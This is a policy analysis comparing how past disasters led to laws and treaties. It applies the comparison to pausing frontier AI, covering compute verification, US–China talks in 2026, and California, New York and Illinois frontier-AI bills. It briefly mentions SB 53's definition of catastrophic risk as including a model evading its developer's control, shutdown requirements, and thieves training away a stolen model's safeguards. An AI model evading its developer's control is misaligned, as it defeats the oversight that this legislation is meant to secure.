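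The National Rifle Association (NRA) opposed both measures. Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, both of whom the NRA had given top ratings, wrote a compromise that would have extended background checks to gun shows and online sales and prohibited a national register of gun owners. On 17 April 2013 it received 54 votes in the Senate, six fewer than it needed to overcome a filibuster. The rifle ban received 40. Opponents pointed out that wider background checks would not have stopped the Sandy Hook gunman, who used weapons his mother had bought legally.

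Connecticut, New York, Maryland and Colorado acted on their own and tightened their gun laws within months. Colorado voters then removed two state senators who had supported the changes, which gave legislators elsewhere a reason to be careful.

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, ten days after another had killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. President Biden signed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act 32 days after the Uvalde shooting. The act allows up to ten business days for checks on buyers under 21, including their juvenile records, and funds state programmes that let courts remove guns from dangerous people. It also bars more people convicted of domestic violence from owning guns. Unlike the 2013 proposal, it leaves most private sales without a background check.

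The Uvalde gunman had bought his rifles legally just after turning 18, so the extra check on young buyers was directly relevant to the attack. The politics had also changed. Gun-control groups formed after Sandy Hook had been organising for nearly a decade, while the NRA had failed in a bankruptcy case and faced a lawsuit over its leaders' spending. The NRA still opposed the act, but 15 Republican senators voted for it. Only two of them faced re-election that year and several were retiring, so the low electoral risk may have mattered as much as the NRA's troubles.

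### Testing four conditions

People who study these cases commonly cite four factors that might decide the outcome: whether a bill was ready, whether blame was clear, whether supporters were organised and whether opponents were weak. The judgements in the table are approximate.

| Event | Ready bill | Clear blame | Organised supporters | Weakened opponents | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
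| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Yes, without pre-sale approval | Yes | Yes | On drug safety only | Strict law | 8 months |
| Thalidomide, 1962 | Yes, mainly about prices | Partly | Few | On drug safety only | Strict law | 3 months from the *Post* article |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strict law | 17 months |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Partly, from state laws | Yes | Yes | Partly | Disclosure law | 22 months |
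| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | Divided | Yes | Yes | Tighter regulation and self-policing | 9 months to the industry body |
| Sandy Hook, 2012 | Yes | Disputed | Yes, but outmatched | No | No federal law | Vote failed after 4 months |
| Uvalde, 2022 | Partly | Disputed | Yes | Partly | Narrow law | 1 month |

All three strict laws grew out of bills that Congress already had, which supports Kingdon's emphasis on preparation. Sandy Hook and the oil spills of the 1970s show that a ready bill isn't enough. But the strictest clauses were newer than the bills they were added to. Copeland and Chapman proposed pre-sale approval only after the Elixir deaths, and the oil bills that Jones described dealt with funds and liability limits, not the design of tankers. This qualifies gabsherm's claim that the content of crisis laws comes almost entirely from earlier proposals. In these cases the existing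 bill mainly supplied sponsors, committees that knew the subject, and a text that members could strengthen.

Clear blame helped safety laws pass when it fell on a product or company that Congress could regulate. Bhopal was an exception, because most Americans blamed Union Carbide and Congress still chose disclosure. When blame falls on an individual, prosecution may replace regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program in 1988 that spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10% of all computers connected to the internet within a day. A court convicted him under an existing computer crime law, but the security weaknesses he had exposed remained. The report uses the case to argue that policy windows for AI may also close.

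Almost every case, including the failures, had organised supporters, so their presence explains little by itself. Thalidomide was the exception, as no large patients' group campaigned for Kefauver's bill and the main doctors' association opposed it. Organisation probably matters more for keeping a bill under consideration between disasters, as the women's groups did in the 1930s, than for the final vote. Birkland's contrast between earthquakes and hurricanes also concerned the years between disasters.

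The weakness of the opponents fits the results best, although Three Mile Island is an exception. Nuclear power was already losing investors and public support in 1979, yet Congress passed no major new restriction on it, perhaps because the NRC could impose restrictions itself. Opponents' weakness is also the hardest condition to measure fairly, since a law's passage makes its opponents look weak in hindsight. Signs that appeared before the vote, such as the NRA's legal and financial trouble, are better evidence. In the two drug cases, opponents were weak only on drug safety. They gave way on that but kept most of what they wanted on advertising in 1938 and on patents in 1962.

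The size of a disaster predicts very little about how strict the next law will be. The law that followed thalidomide, which affected about 17 babies in the United States, was stricter than the one that followed thousands of deaths in Bhopal. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill, which released less than a tenth as much oil as Ixtoc I. Voting rules can matter more than size. In 2013, background checks for gun buyers won 54 votes in the Senate, enough to pass if there had been no filibuster.

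Seven cases can't establish which of the conditions is necessary. Four conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations have no example. Anyone judging which conditions were present also already knows how each case ended, which could bias the judgment. The cases are better for ruling out simple explanations, because a strict law did not always follow when a bill was finished, a company was guilty or thousands of people had died.

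### Hasty laws and lasting ones

Laws passed soon after a disaster have often needed fixing. After the *Torrey Canyon* tanker spill off Britain in 1967 and an oil-well blowout off Santa Barbara, California, in 1969, Congress passed a law that made spillers pay for cleanup but set low limits on their liability. By 1989, according to Jones, the government had committed nearly $150 million from the resulting fund and recovered only $82.5 million. Congress also created separate funds for the Alaskan pipeline, deepwater ports and offshore drilling, each with its own rules. A comprehensive bill, long fought over, was partly meant to fix these earlier laws.

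*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the drug laws' animal-testing rules "crisis-driven regulatory panic", because thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals. But it does cause them in some breeds of rabbit, so this is a better argument against relying on rodents than against animal testing in general.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the requirement to prove effectiveness had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. Other researchers replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries. The requirement certainly made development slower and more expensive. *Orphans in the Market* traces the idea of "orphan" drugs, which treat conditions too rare to repay the cost of development, to the period after the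 amendments. In 1984 Congress extended patents to make up for time lost to testing and review. Wilkening notes that Kefauver had wanted the opposite. But the FDA also used its new powers to review older drugs, and it removed most fixed combinations of antibiotics from the market.

Speed alone does not easily explain these faults. Kefauver's staff had studied the industry for years before the thalidomide story broke, and Congress took 15 months to pass its first law after Santa Barbara. The law passed after Uvalde was the quickest of the seven, but it was narrow because that was all ten Republican senators would accept, not because Congress lacked time to write a broader one.

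The laws that lasted gave someone a continuing reason to defend or obey them. Drug companies built their research around clinical trials, and approval became valuable to them because doctors trusted it. Shipowners who had paid for double hulls had no reason to want cheaper single-hulled competitors back. Congress had the National Academies review the double-hull rule, but the rule would stay in force unless someone acted to change it. The 1994 ban on semi-automatic rifles, by contrast, expired after ten years because Congress didn't renew it, and supporters couldn't find the votes to restore it even after Sandy Hook.

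Disclosure laws can last for similar reasons. In 2006, the Environmental Protection Agency let companies report less about their chemical releases. The communities, journalists and state officials who used the data objected, and Congress restored the old requirements in 2009.

A weak law can also last for a long time and block stronger ones. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the warning that American cigarette packets had to carry from 1966, that smoking "may be hazardous". Tobacco companies had lobbied for this mild wording, and the federal rule preempted stronger efforts by the states, such as a South Dakota proposal to put a skull and crossbones on every packet. They use the case to argue that early decisions about disclosure can have effects for decades, but do not suggest that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives.

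The Oil Pollution Act left states more room to make their own rules. Rhode Island later required every tank barge to have either a double hull or an escort tug by 2001, 14 years before the last federal deadline for barges. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the act's protection for state law covered liability and cleanup, and did not let states write their own general rules for the design and operation of tankers.

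## Crises and international agreements

Congress could pass all of these laws on its own, but a verified halt to frontier AI would also need the consent of other governments. Rival governments would have to accept the same treaty text and have some way to check each other's compliance.

One comparison of past warning shots covers Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer and COVID-19. These events were chosen because they are well documented, are often cited by people in AI governance, and led to very different amounts of cooperation. Three of the four led to treaties, but a sample chosen for its variety can't show how often shocks produce treaties. The comparison suggests five conditions that make an agreement more likely: an institution that can convene governments and draft a text, clear evidence of what caused the harm, harm that crosses borders, governments with compatible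 interests, and an existing solution.

The Three Mile Island accident lacked at least one of these, because almost no radiation escaped and none of it threatened another country. The United States could fix the faults with its own rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed its voluntary safety standards and in 1982 began sending experts to examine plants, but only at the host country's request.

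### Chernobyl and the ozone hole

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until 28 April, when workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected the fallout and Swedish officials demanded an explanation. A week later, Western leaders meeting in Tokyo called for a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents, and Mikhail Gorbachev proposed something similar on 14 May. Government experts drafted two conventions in Vienna that summer, and the IAEA's member states adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

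Three Mile Island led to no treaty, but after it the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance and on reporting releases that cross borders. The drafters of the treaties that followed the next accident could draw on these guidelines. The Soviet Union was also a member of the IAEA, which made the agency a more acceptable host than any Western government would have been.

The Convention on Early Notification requires a country to notify the IAEA and any state that may be affected of an accident that could send a significant amount of radiation across a border. The country must give the time, place and nature of the accident. The duty covers accidents at military reactors but not those involving nuclear weapons, which countries may report voluntarily. Under the Convention on Assistance, a country that is asked for help must promptly say whether it can help, but it does not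 have to do so.

Neither convention limits how countries build or run reactors, requires them to admit foreign inspectors, or gives anyone the power to shut down a plant. The Soviet Union restarted the other three reactors at Chernobyl, and the last of them ran until December 2000. The world's worst nuclear accident quickly produced the equivalent of an AI incident-reporting rule and a promise to consider requests for help. A 1994 convention went further, requiring countries to license their nuclear plants and submit safety reports for other governments to review, but it has no penalties. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed amending the convention to require upgrades to older plants. Governments settled for a non-binding declaration in 2015.

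Even a duty to report is hard to enforce without inspections. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals. Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no government reported one to the IAEA.

The ozone treaty was much stricter. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, and the industry resisted regulation for a decade. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in May 1985. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999 and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out.

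Governments had signed a framework convention on ozone two months before the discovery of the ozone hole, so they had a forum for negotiating limits on CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986 and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. A frontier AI company would have no comparable substitute to sell during a pause.

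### Why diplomacy on AI is stuck

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding global rules for AI may only become possible after a crisis. They think the United States has no reason to restrict its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. They also think China can't accept checks that would let outsiders see confidential model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Countries without frontier developers mostly want access to the technology, and many fear losing it if they push for strict rules.

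Wilkinson and colleagues also see international institutions and regulators as too weak to break the deadlock. The UN usually works by consensus, which tends to reduce an agreement to what the least willing government will accept. The European Union set aside €1 billion to enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026. Governments therefore depend on developers for much of what they know about frontier models. Wilkinson and colleagues add that declining trust in science and the media makes it harder for countries to agree on the facts.

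To see what might change this, they studied three crises, chosen because they differed in scale and in how people responded. They attribute the outcomes to four factors: whether people see the event as a shared threat, whether someone has legitimate authority to act, whether governments already have channels for coordination, and whether the main actors' incentives align. These factors overlap heavily with the conditions from the comparison of warning shots, but three cases are too few to show which matter most.

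### Strict banking rules without a treaty

The financial crisis of 2007–08 led countries to coordinate financial regulation more closely. Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, held their first summit in Washington two months later. In April 2009 they turned the Financial Stability Forum, a group of regulators from richer countries, into the Financial Stability Board. The Board had more members, including China, and a mandate to monitor risks to the financial system and coordinate new rules.

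The rules on bank capital came from the Basel Committee, which central bankers had set up in 1974 after an earlier bank failure. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses. Under the old standard, a bank with $100 billion of assets, weighted by risk, needed at least $2 billion of the safest kind of capital. Basel III, published in December 2010, raised this to $4.5 billion, plus a buffer of $2.5 billion that a bank could use only if it restricted dividends and bonuses. The committee also scores the largest banks on size, complexity and connections to other banks, and those that score above a set threshold must hold more capital and face closer supervision.

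These agreements are not treaties. The Financial Stability Board's charter creates no legal rights or obligations, and the Basel Committee's decisions bind banks only because national governments write them into domestic law. Their lack of legal force made Basel III easier to agree on, since no parliament had to ratify it, but also easier to delay or weaken. In 2014 the committee's own reviewers found the EU's version "materially non-compliant" and could do little except publish the finding. The committee agreed on the final part of the package in 2017, and the United States had still not adopted it eight years later.

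Wilkinson and colleagues credit the speed of the response to emergency powers concentrated in central banks and finance ministries. They attribute countries' willingness to cooperate to the fact that all the major economies faced bank failures and frozen credit at once. This doesn't fully explain the cooperation, because Canada and China adopted Basel III even though none of their large banks failed. Their banks needed the trust of foreign partners and regulators, and every government worried that its banks would lose business if only some countries raised their standards. A shared interest in common rules can apparently make up for unequal harm. AI developers also don't want to be the only ones to slow down, but a pause would stop their main work, while Basel III let banks keep trading.

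Poorer economies suffered from the crisis but had little say in the reforms that followed. Wilkinson and colleagues expect the same to happen to any government that hasn't prepared for an AI crisis.

### WannaCry and COVID-19

WannaCry was a program that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted over a third of England's National Health Service trusts, at a cost of £92 million. A security researcher stopped it by registering a web address that the program checked before spreading. Investigators later linked the attack to North Korea. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but Wilkinson and colleagues found that little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act or a prepared plan.

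They give the WannaCry attack some credit for clarifying that states should not target hospitals and other critical infrastructure. This seems generous, because UN experts had already agreed on such a norm in 2015, and the next round of UN talks on cyber rules collapsed a month after the attack. An attack by a hostile government may only strengthen the victim's wish for better defences, and an AI-assisted cyberattack could easily have the same effect.

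COVID-19 was far more destructive than any of the other shocks. Governments reported more than 7 million deaths, and estimates of the true toll range from 19 to 36 million. The World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948, already had binding regulations on outbreaks. But WHO could not compel governments to act, scientists and politicians disputed where the virus came from, and rich countries bought most of the early vaccines for themselves.

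WHO's members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after the United States had left the negotiations. The agreement covers preparedness and the sharing of medical supplies, but it expressly gives WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations. Members postponed deciding how countries would share samples of dangerous germs and the benefits from studying them, which was the hardest question, and no country could sign the agreement until they settled it. SARS killed fewer than 800 people in 2003, but it led to a binding revision of WHO's outbreak regulations within two years, partly because WHO had been working on one since 1995.

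| Shock | Main international result | Time to agreement | Legally binding? | Restricts the dangerous activity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Two conventions on warning and assistance | 5 months | Yes | No |
| Ozone hole | Montreal Protocol | 28 months | Yes | Yes |
| Financial crisis | Basel III | 27 months from Lehman's failure | Only through national law | Yes |
| WannaCry | No new agreement | – | – | – |
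| COVID-19 | Pandemic Agreement | 64 months from WHO's emergency declaration | Yes, once in force | No |

The fastest agreement required the least of governments. The two that restricted an industry each took more than two years, even though negotiators had an existing forum and years of technical work to draw on. A pause on frontier AI would be stricter than either, and agreeing to one within months of an incident would have no precedent in these cases.

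International action came faster after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Seventeen days later, the UN Security Council required every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. Such a resolution binds all UN members without ratification, but the United States and China can each veto one. The measure also targeted groups that no permanent member wanted to protect, whereas a pause would restrict the permanent members' own companies.

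### Preparing treaties and triggers in advance

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend writing agreements before a crisis and keeping them ready. Governments would settle the scope, main obligations and technical language, and leave the most contentious questions about enforcement until later. The text would be modular, so negotiators could choose the parts that fit the event, such as those on biological weapons or financial system failures. Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which limits a group of powerful greenhouse gases. Drafts circulated for years before governments were ready to agree.

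The drafts would work alongside domestic emergency powers that take effect under conditions defined in advance. Once an event met those conditions, a government could demand data from a developer, temporarily restrict a system and contact other governments through a channel that officials had already tested. Courts would oversee these powers. The paper also proposes giving government AI safety institutes, which currently test models and advise ministers, a formal role in crisis response.

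COVID-19 suggests a limit to this advice. WHO already had a trigger, the declaration of an international emergency, and used it on 30 January 2020, but many governments did little until March. The thresholds for large banks work better because regulators have a legal duty to impose the surcharge. A trigger for AI would probably need the same kind of domestic law behind it, which legislatures would still have to pass. A draft that leaves enforcement until later is easier to write but less useful in a crisis, since governments would have to negotiate the most difficult part under pressure.

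### What a verified pause would require

An AI incident could meet some of the conditions for an agreement. Harm could easily cross borders, because people worldwide use the same models. The cause would often be harder to establish than for Chernobyl, since investigators might disagree about whether to blame the model, the company that deployed it or someone who misused it. No international body for AI has the IAEA's combination of technical staff, experience in drafting treaties and a membership that includes the rival powers. The network of national AI safety institutes has some of the expertise but not the authority.

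Whether a solution is available depends largely on verification. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes. To verify a ban on those, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. Better seismic instruments might have made a complete ban politically possible sooner, although both governments also had military reasons to continue testing.

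In their review of verification methods, Scher and Thiergart rate feasibility on the assumption that the major powers have political will "similar to the U.S. response to 9/11, but globally". On that assumption, they rate a registry of who owns AI chips and where the chips are as highly feasible within a year. The ratings therefore indicate whether governments that wanted a deal could verify it, not how likely governments are to want one. Scher and Thiergart also assume an opponent with a lot to gain by cheating, which might spend billions of dollars on a secret project.

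The review deals mainly with a limit on large training runs. Inspectors would first find the chips and then check that the data centre's operator had used them as declared. One method is to repeat a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. The operator would then have to show that the unverified chip time is too small for a forbidden run.

A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If a forbidden run takes 2 million chip-hours, inspectors have to account for about 91% of the total to rule one out. If ten such data centres could share the work over a network, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the chip-hours across all ten. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for the run, the share inspectors could leave unaccounted for would also halve.

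Another method avoids much of this accounting by restricting how fast data can move between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection would be enough for answering users' questions but far too slow for many groups to train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access to the data centre but would not need to see any code. This weakens the claim that China could never accept verification because it would expose model weights. Chinese and American officials might still refuse to let each other's inspectors into the buildings.

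A pause would be harder to verify than a limit on training runs. Developers can improve a model after its main training, or by giving it more computing power when it answers, and a limit on large runs would not cover either method. Scher and Thiergart leave a global pause to future work and do not discuss how governments would punish a violation. Detecting a breach would give other countries a reason to resume their own development, which might deter cheating or end the agreement.

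### US–China talks in 2026

The United States and China discussed AI several times in 2026 without a catastrophe forcing them to, which shows that ordinary diplomacy can start a conversation, but it had not produced a binding limit by early December. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that President Trump and President Xi Jinping talked about AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing. Specialists who assessed that summit in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were uncertain how promising its new channels for dialogue were.

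Officials then held talks that Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes as the two countries' first AI dialogue, although the Biden administration had discussed AI risk with China in Geneva in 2024. In July, before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. If each side sees talks as a sign of the other's weakness, it has less reason to offer concessions.

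Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists outcomes including a regular AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the summit's working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

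The incident channel resembles the first part of the Chernobyl response, but Xinhua's list doesn't define an incident, require either country to report one or set a deadline. That makes the channel more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They agreed to ban atmospheric nuclear tests that August and to limit missiles in 1972. A channel can therefore come before stricter agreements, but narrowly avoiding a nuclear war probably did more than the hotline to make the two governments negotiate.

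Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Asia-Pacific summit there, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed on basic guardrails and that Washington had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's appeal but no agreement on AI.

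A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement is broader than a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it would be very difficult to verify and would not slow the development of frontier models.

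Trump objected to global rules, which leaves some room for a deal between the United States and China. Such a deal would cover most frontier development and need only two signatures at first. Each government would still have to believe it could detect cheating by the other. The tighter chip controls also suggest that the United States was still trying to stay ahead.

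## Frontier AI bills from 2023 to 2026: what passed and what was removed

The European Union and three American states passed binding rules for frontier developers, while talks between the United States and China produced no binding limit. Legislatures publish their drafts, so sponsors' original proposals can be compared with what became law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared nine state, European and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026. It found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while more modest ones, close to existing industry practice, had passed. Under all nine frameworks, developers are expected to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess a model's dangers and take steps to reduce them.

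### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold taken from President Biden's 2023 executive order. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes an early version. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out the model having a "hazardous capability", such as making it much easier to build a biological weapon, and certify its answer under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not rule this out needed safeguards, including the ability to shut the model down, and could not start training while an unreasonable risk remained. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue standards. After harm or an imminent threat, a court could order the developer to delete the model. This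 came close to licensing, except that developers certified themselves and did not need an official's approval.

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, and opposition grew over the summer. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI, told Wiener that the bill would miss its goals and weaken America's lead. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. In a letter of 23 July, it argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so a state agency might well require the wrong ones (Anthropic, 2024). The company's own safety policy had taken months to draft and still proved ambiguous in many places when staff first applied it to a product.

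In its letter, Anthropic proposed that companies write their own safety protocols. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a company's poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. Anthropic called this liability the core of its proposal.

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. The amendments, which Calvin lists on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, removed the perjury clause, the new agency and a requirement for uniform prices. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" rather than give "reasonable assurance", and they could be fined only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Anthropic had asked for most of these changes. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's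 AI safety bill* describes the limit on enforcement as the most important amendment and argues that it made the bill much less protective, because the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent practices before harm was imminent.

Some changes made the bill stricter. The early version mentioned audits only briefly, but by the time the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee considered the bill, it included third-party audits of developers' risk assessments. In August, Wiener kept the audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and a requirement that cloud companies check who was buying enough computing power to train a covered model. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the amended bill could meaningfully help prevent serious risks but still objected to the auditing provisions. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's speaker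 that substantial problems remained.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) still prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or using it for much beyond training and testing, and let the attorney general ask a court to enforce this. The shutdown clause was milder than its nickname, the "kill switch", suggests. It required developers to be able to stop training and turn off the copies they controlled, and to write down in advance when they would do so, but it did not give any official the power to order a shutdown.

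The Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and could create "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe. His objection doesn't explain his later choices well, because the law he signed a year later uses the same computing threshold and also ignores how people use the model. The two differ mainly in what they require of developers.

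### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues, published in June 2025. It favoured publication of safety practices, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent assessment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* quotes the report as calling openness and outside checks on risk "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare".

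Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on these recommendations. When he announced the expanded version that summer, he ended one message with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The July text required audits, but that requirement was gone by 5 September.

In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had removed them. An Assembly committee that deliberates in secret weakened SB 53 on 29 August, and a second round of amendments followed a week later. Wiener's spokesman said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics, but the senator's staff would not say who had asked for any particular edit. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three days after the second round. California Senate Office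 of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) still listed the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a trade group, as opponents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

| Provision | SB 1047 as sent to the governor | SB 53 as signed | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | No | CSIS points to industry opposition |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No named person or group |
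| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Developers only disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Anthropic had objected in 2024; nobody has taken credit for the 2025 deletion |
| Liability | State could sue for damages; a poor protocol would count against the developer | Nothing added to existing law | Wiener announced it |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training-compute cost, then 30%, after harm or imminent risk | $1 million per violation, with no harm needed | Unknown; an earlier draft of SB 53 had $10 million |
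| Incident reporting | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Anthropic asked for 15 days in 2024 |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees in safety roles | Anthropic asked to exclude contractors in 2024 |
| Published safety framework | Yes, and the attorney general could read the full text | Yes, but the state has no right to see redacted parts | The Chamber of Commerce had opposed the 2024 process |
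| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | No | Anthropic asked for removal in 2024 |

SB 53 is closer to Anthropic's July 2024 letter than to SB 1047. It has the 15-day deadline and lets companies write their own frameworks, and it doesn't require checks on cloud customers, cover contractors, or create a new regulator. But it leaves out the added liability that Anthropic had offered in exchange for lighter supervision. The resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic caused these changes, since trade groups also opposed much of SB 1047.

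The law makes large developers' voluntary promises enforceable. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it does not. But the company may change the framework, even to relax a rule it finds inconvenient, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

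For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $100 million, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. But under SB 53, a developer can be fined for a false statement or a late report even if it harms nobody. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 also explicitly includes a model evading its developer's control in its definition of catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

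One small edit, to the rule on reporting stolen model weights, may matter more than the fines. The July draft required developers to report a theft if it could lead to a safety risk, but the final law requires a report only if someone dies or is injured. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model but had not yet used it, the developer would not have to tell California. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that a thief with full control of a model could train away its safeguards.

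### New York starts from California's text

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The bill prohibited developers from releasing unsafe models and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Earlier versions also included annual audits and whistleblower protections.

Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her counterproposal copied SB 53 almost word for word. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes a stalemate in which she treated this as her best offer, but the sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, could not accept it. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency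 bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry on one side and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules on the other.

The sponsors restored some of what had been removed. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, even if they only reasonably believe one has occurred, and must explain in detail how they handle risks. The state's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules. But the act no longer bans the release of unsafe models, and it applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, whereas the original bill used a developer's spending on computing power as the test. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a frontier model and avoid the main duties. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the agreed amendments in March 2026.

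CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved towards a less controversial text once it existed. New York fits both this description and the earlier veto-player example, in which a mild law makes a stricter one harder to pass. Bores drew the opposite conclusion, telling Route Fifty that the deal had shown SB 53 was "not the ceiling", and the next state to act gave his view some support.

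### Why audits passed in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 also builds on the California and New York laws, but it requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, and that the law covers auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. The law also gives employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and access to a state hotline. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

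| Provision | RAISE before the governor's changes | RAISE as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | No | No | No |
| Independent audits | In the introduced bill | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | In the introduced bill | No | Yes |
| Incident reporting | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours or 15 days; accounts differ |
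| Maximum fine for repeat violations | $30 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |

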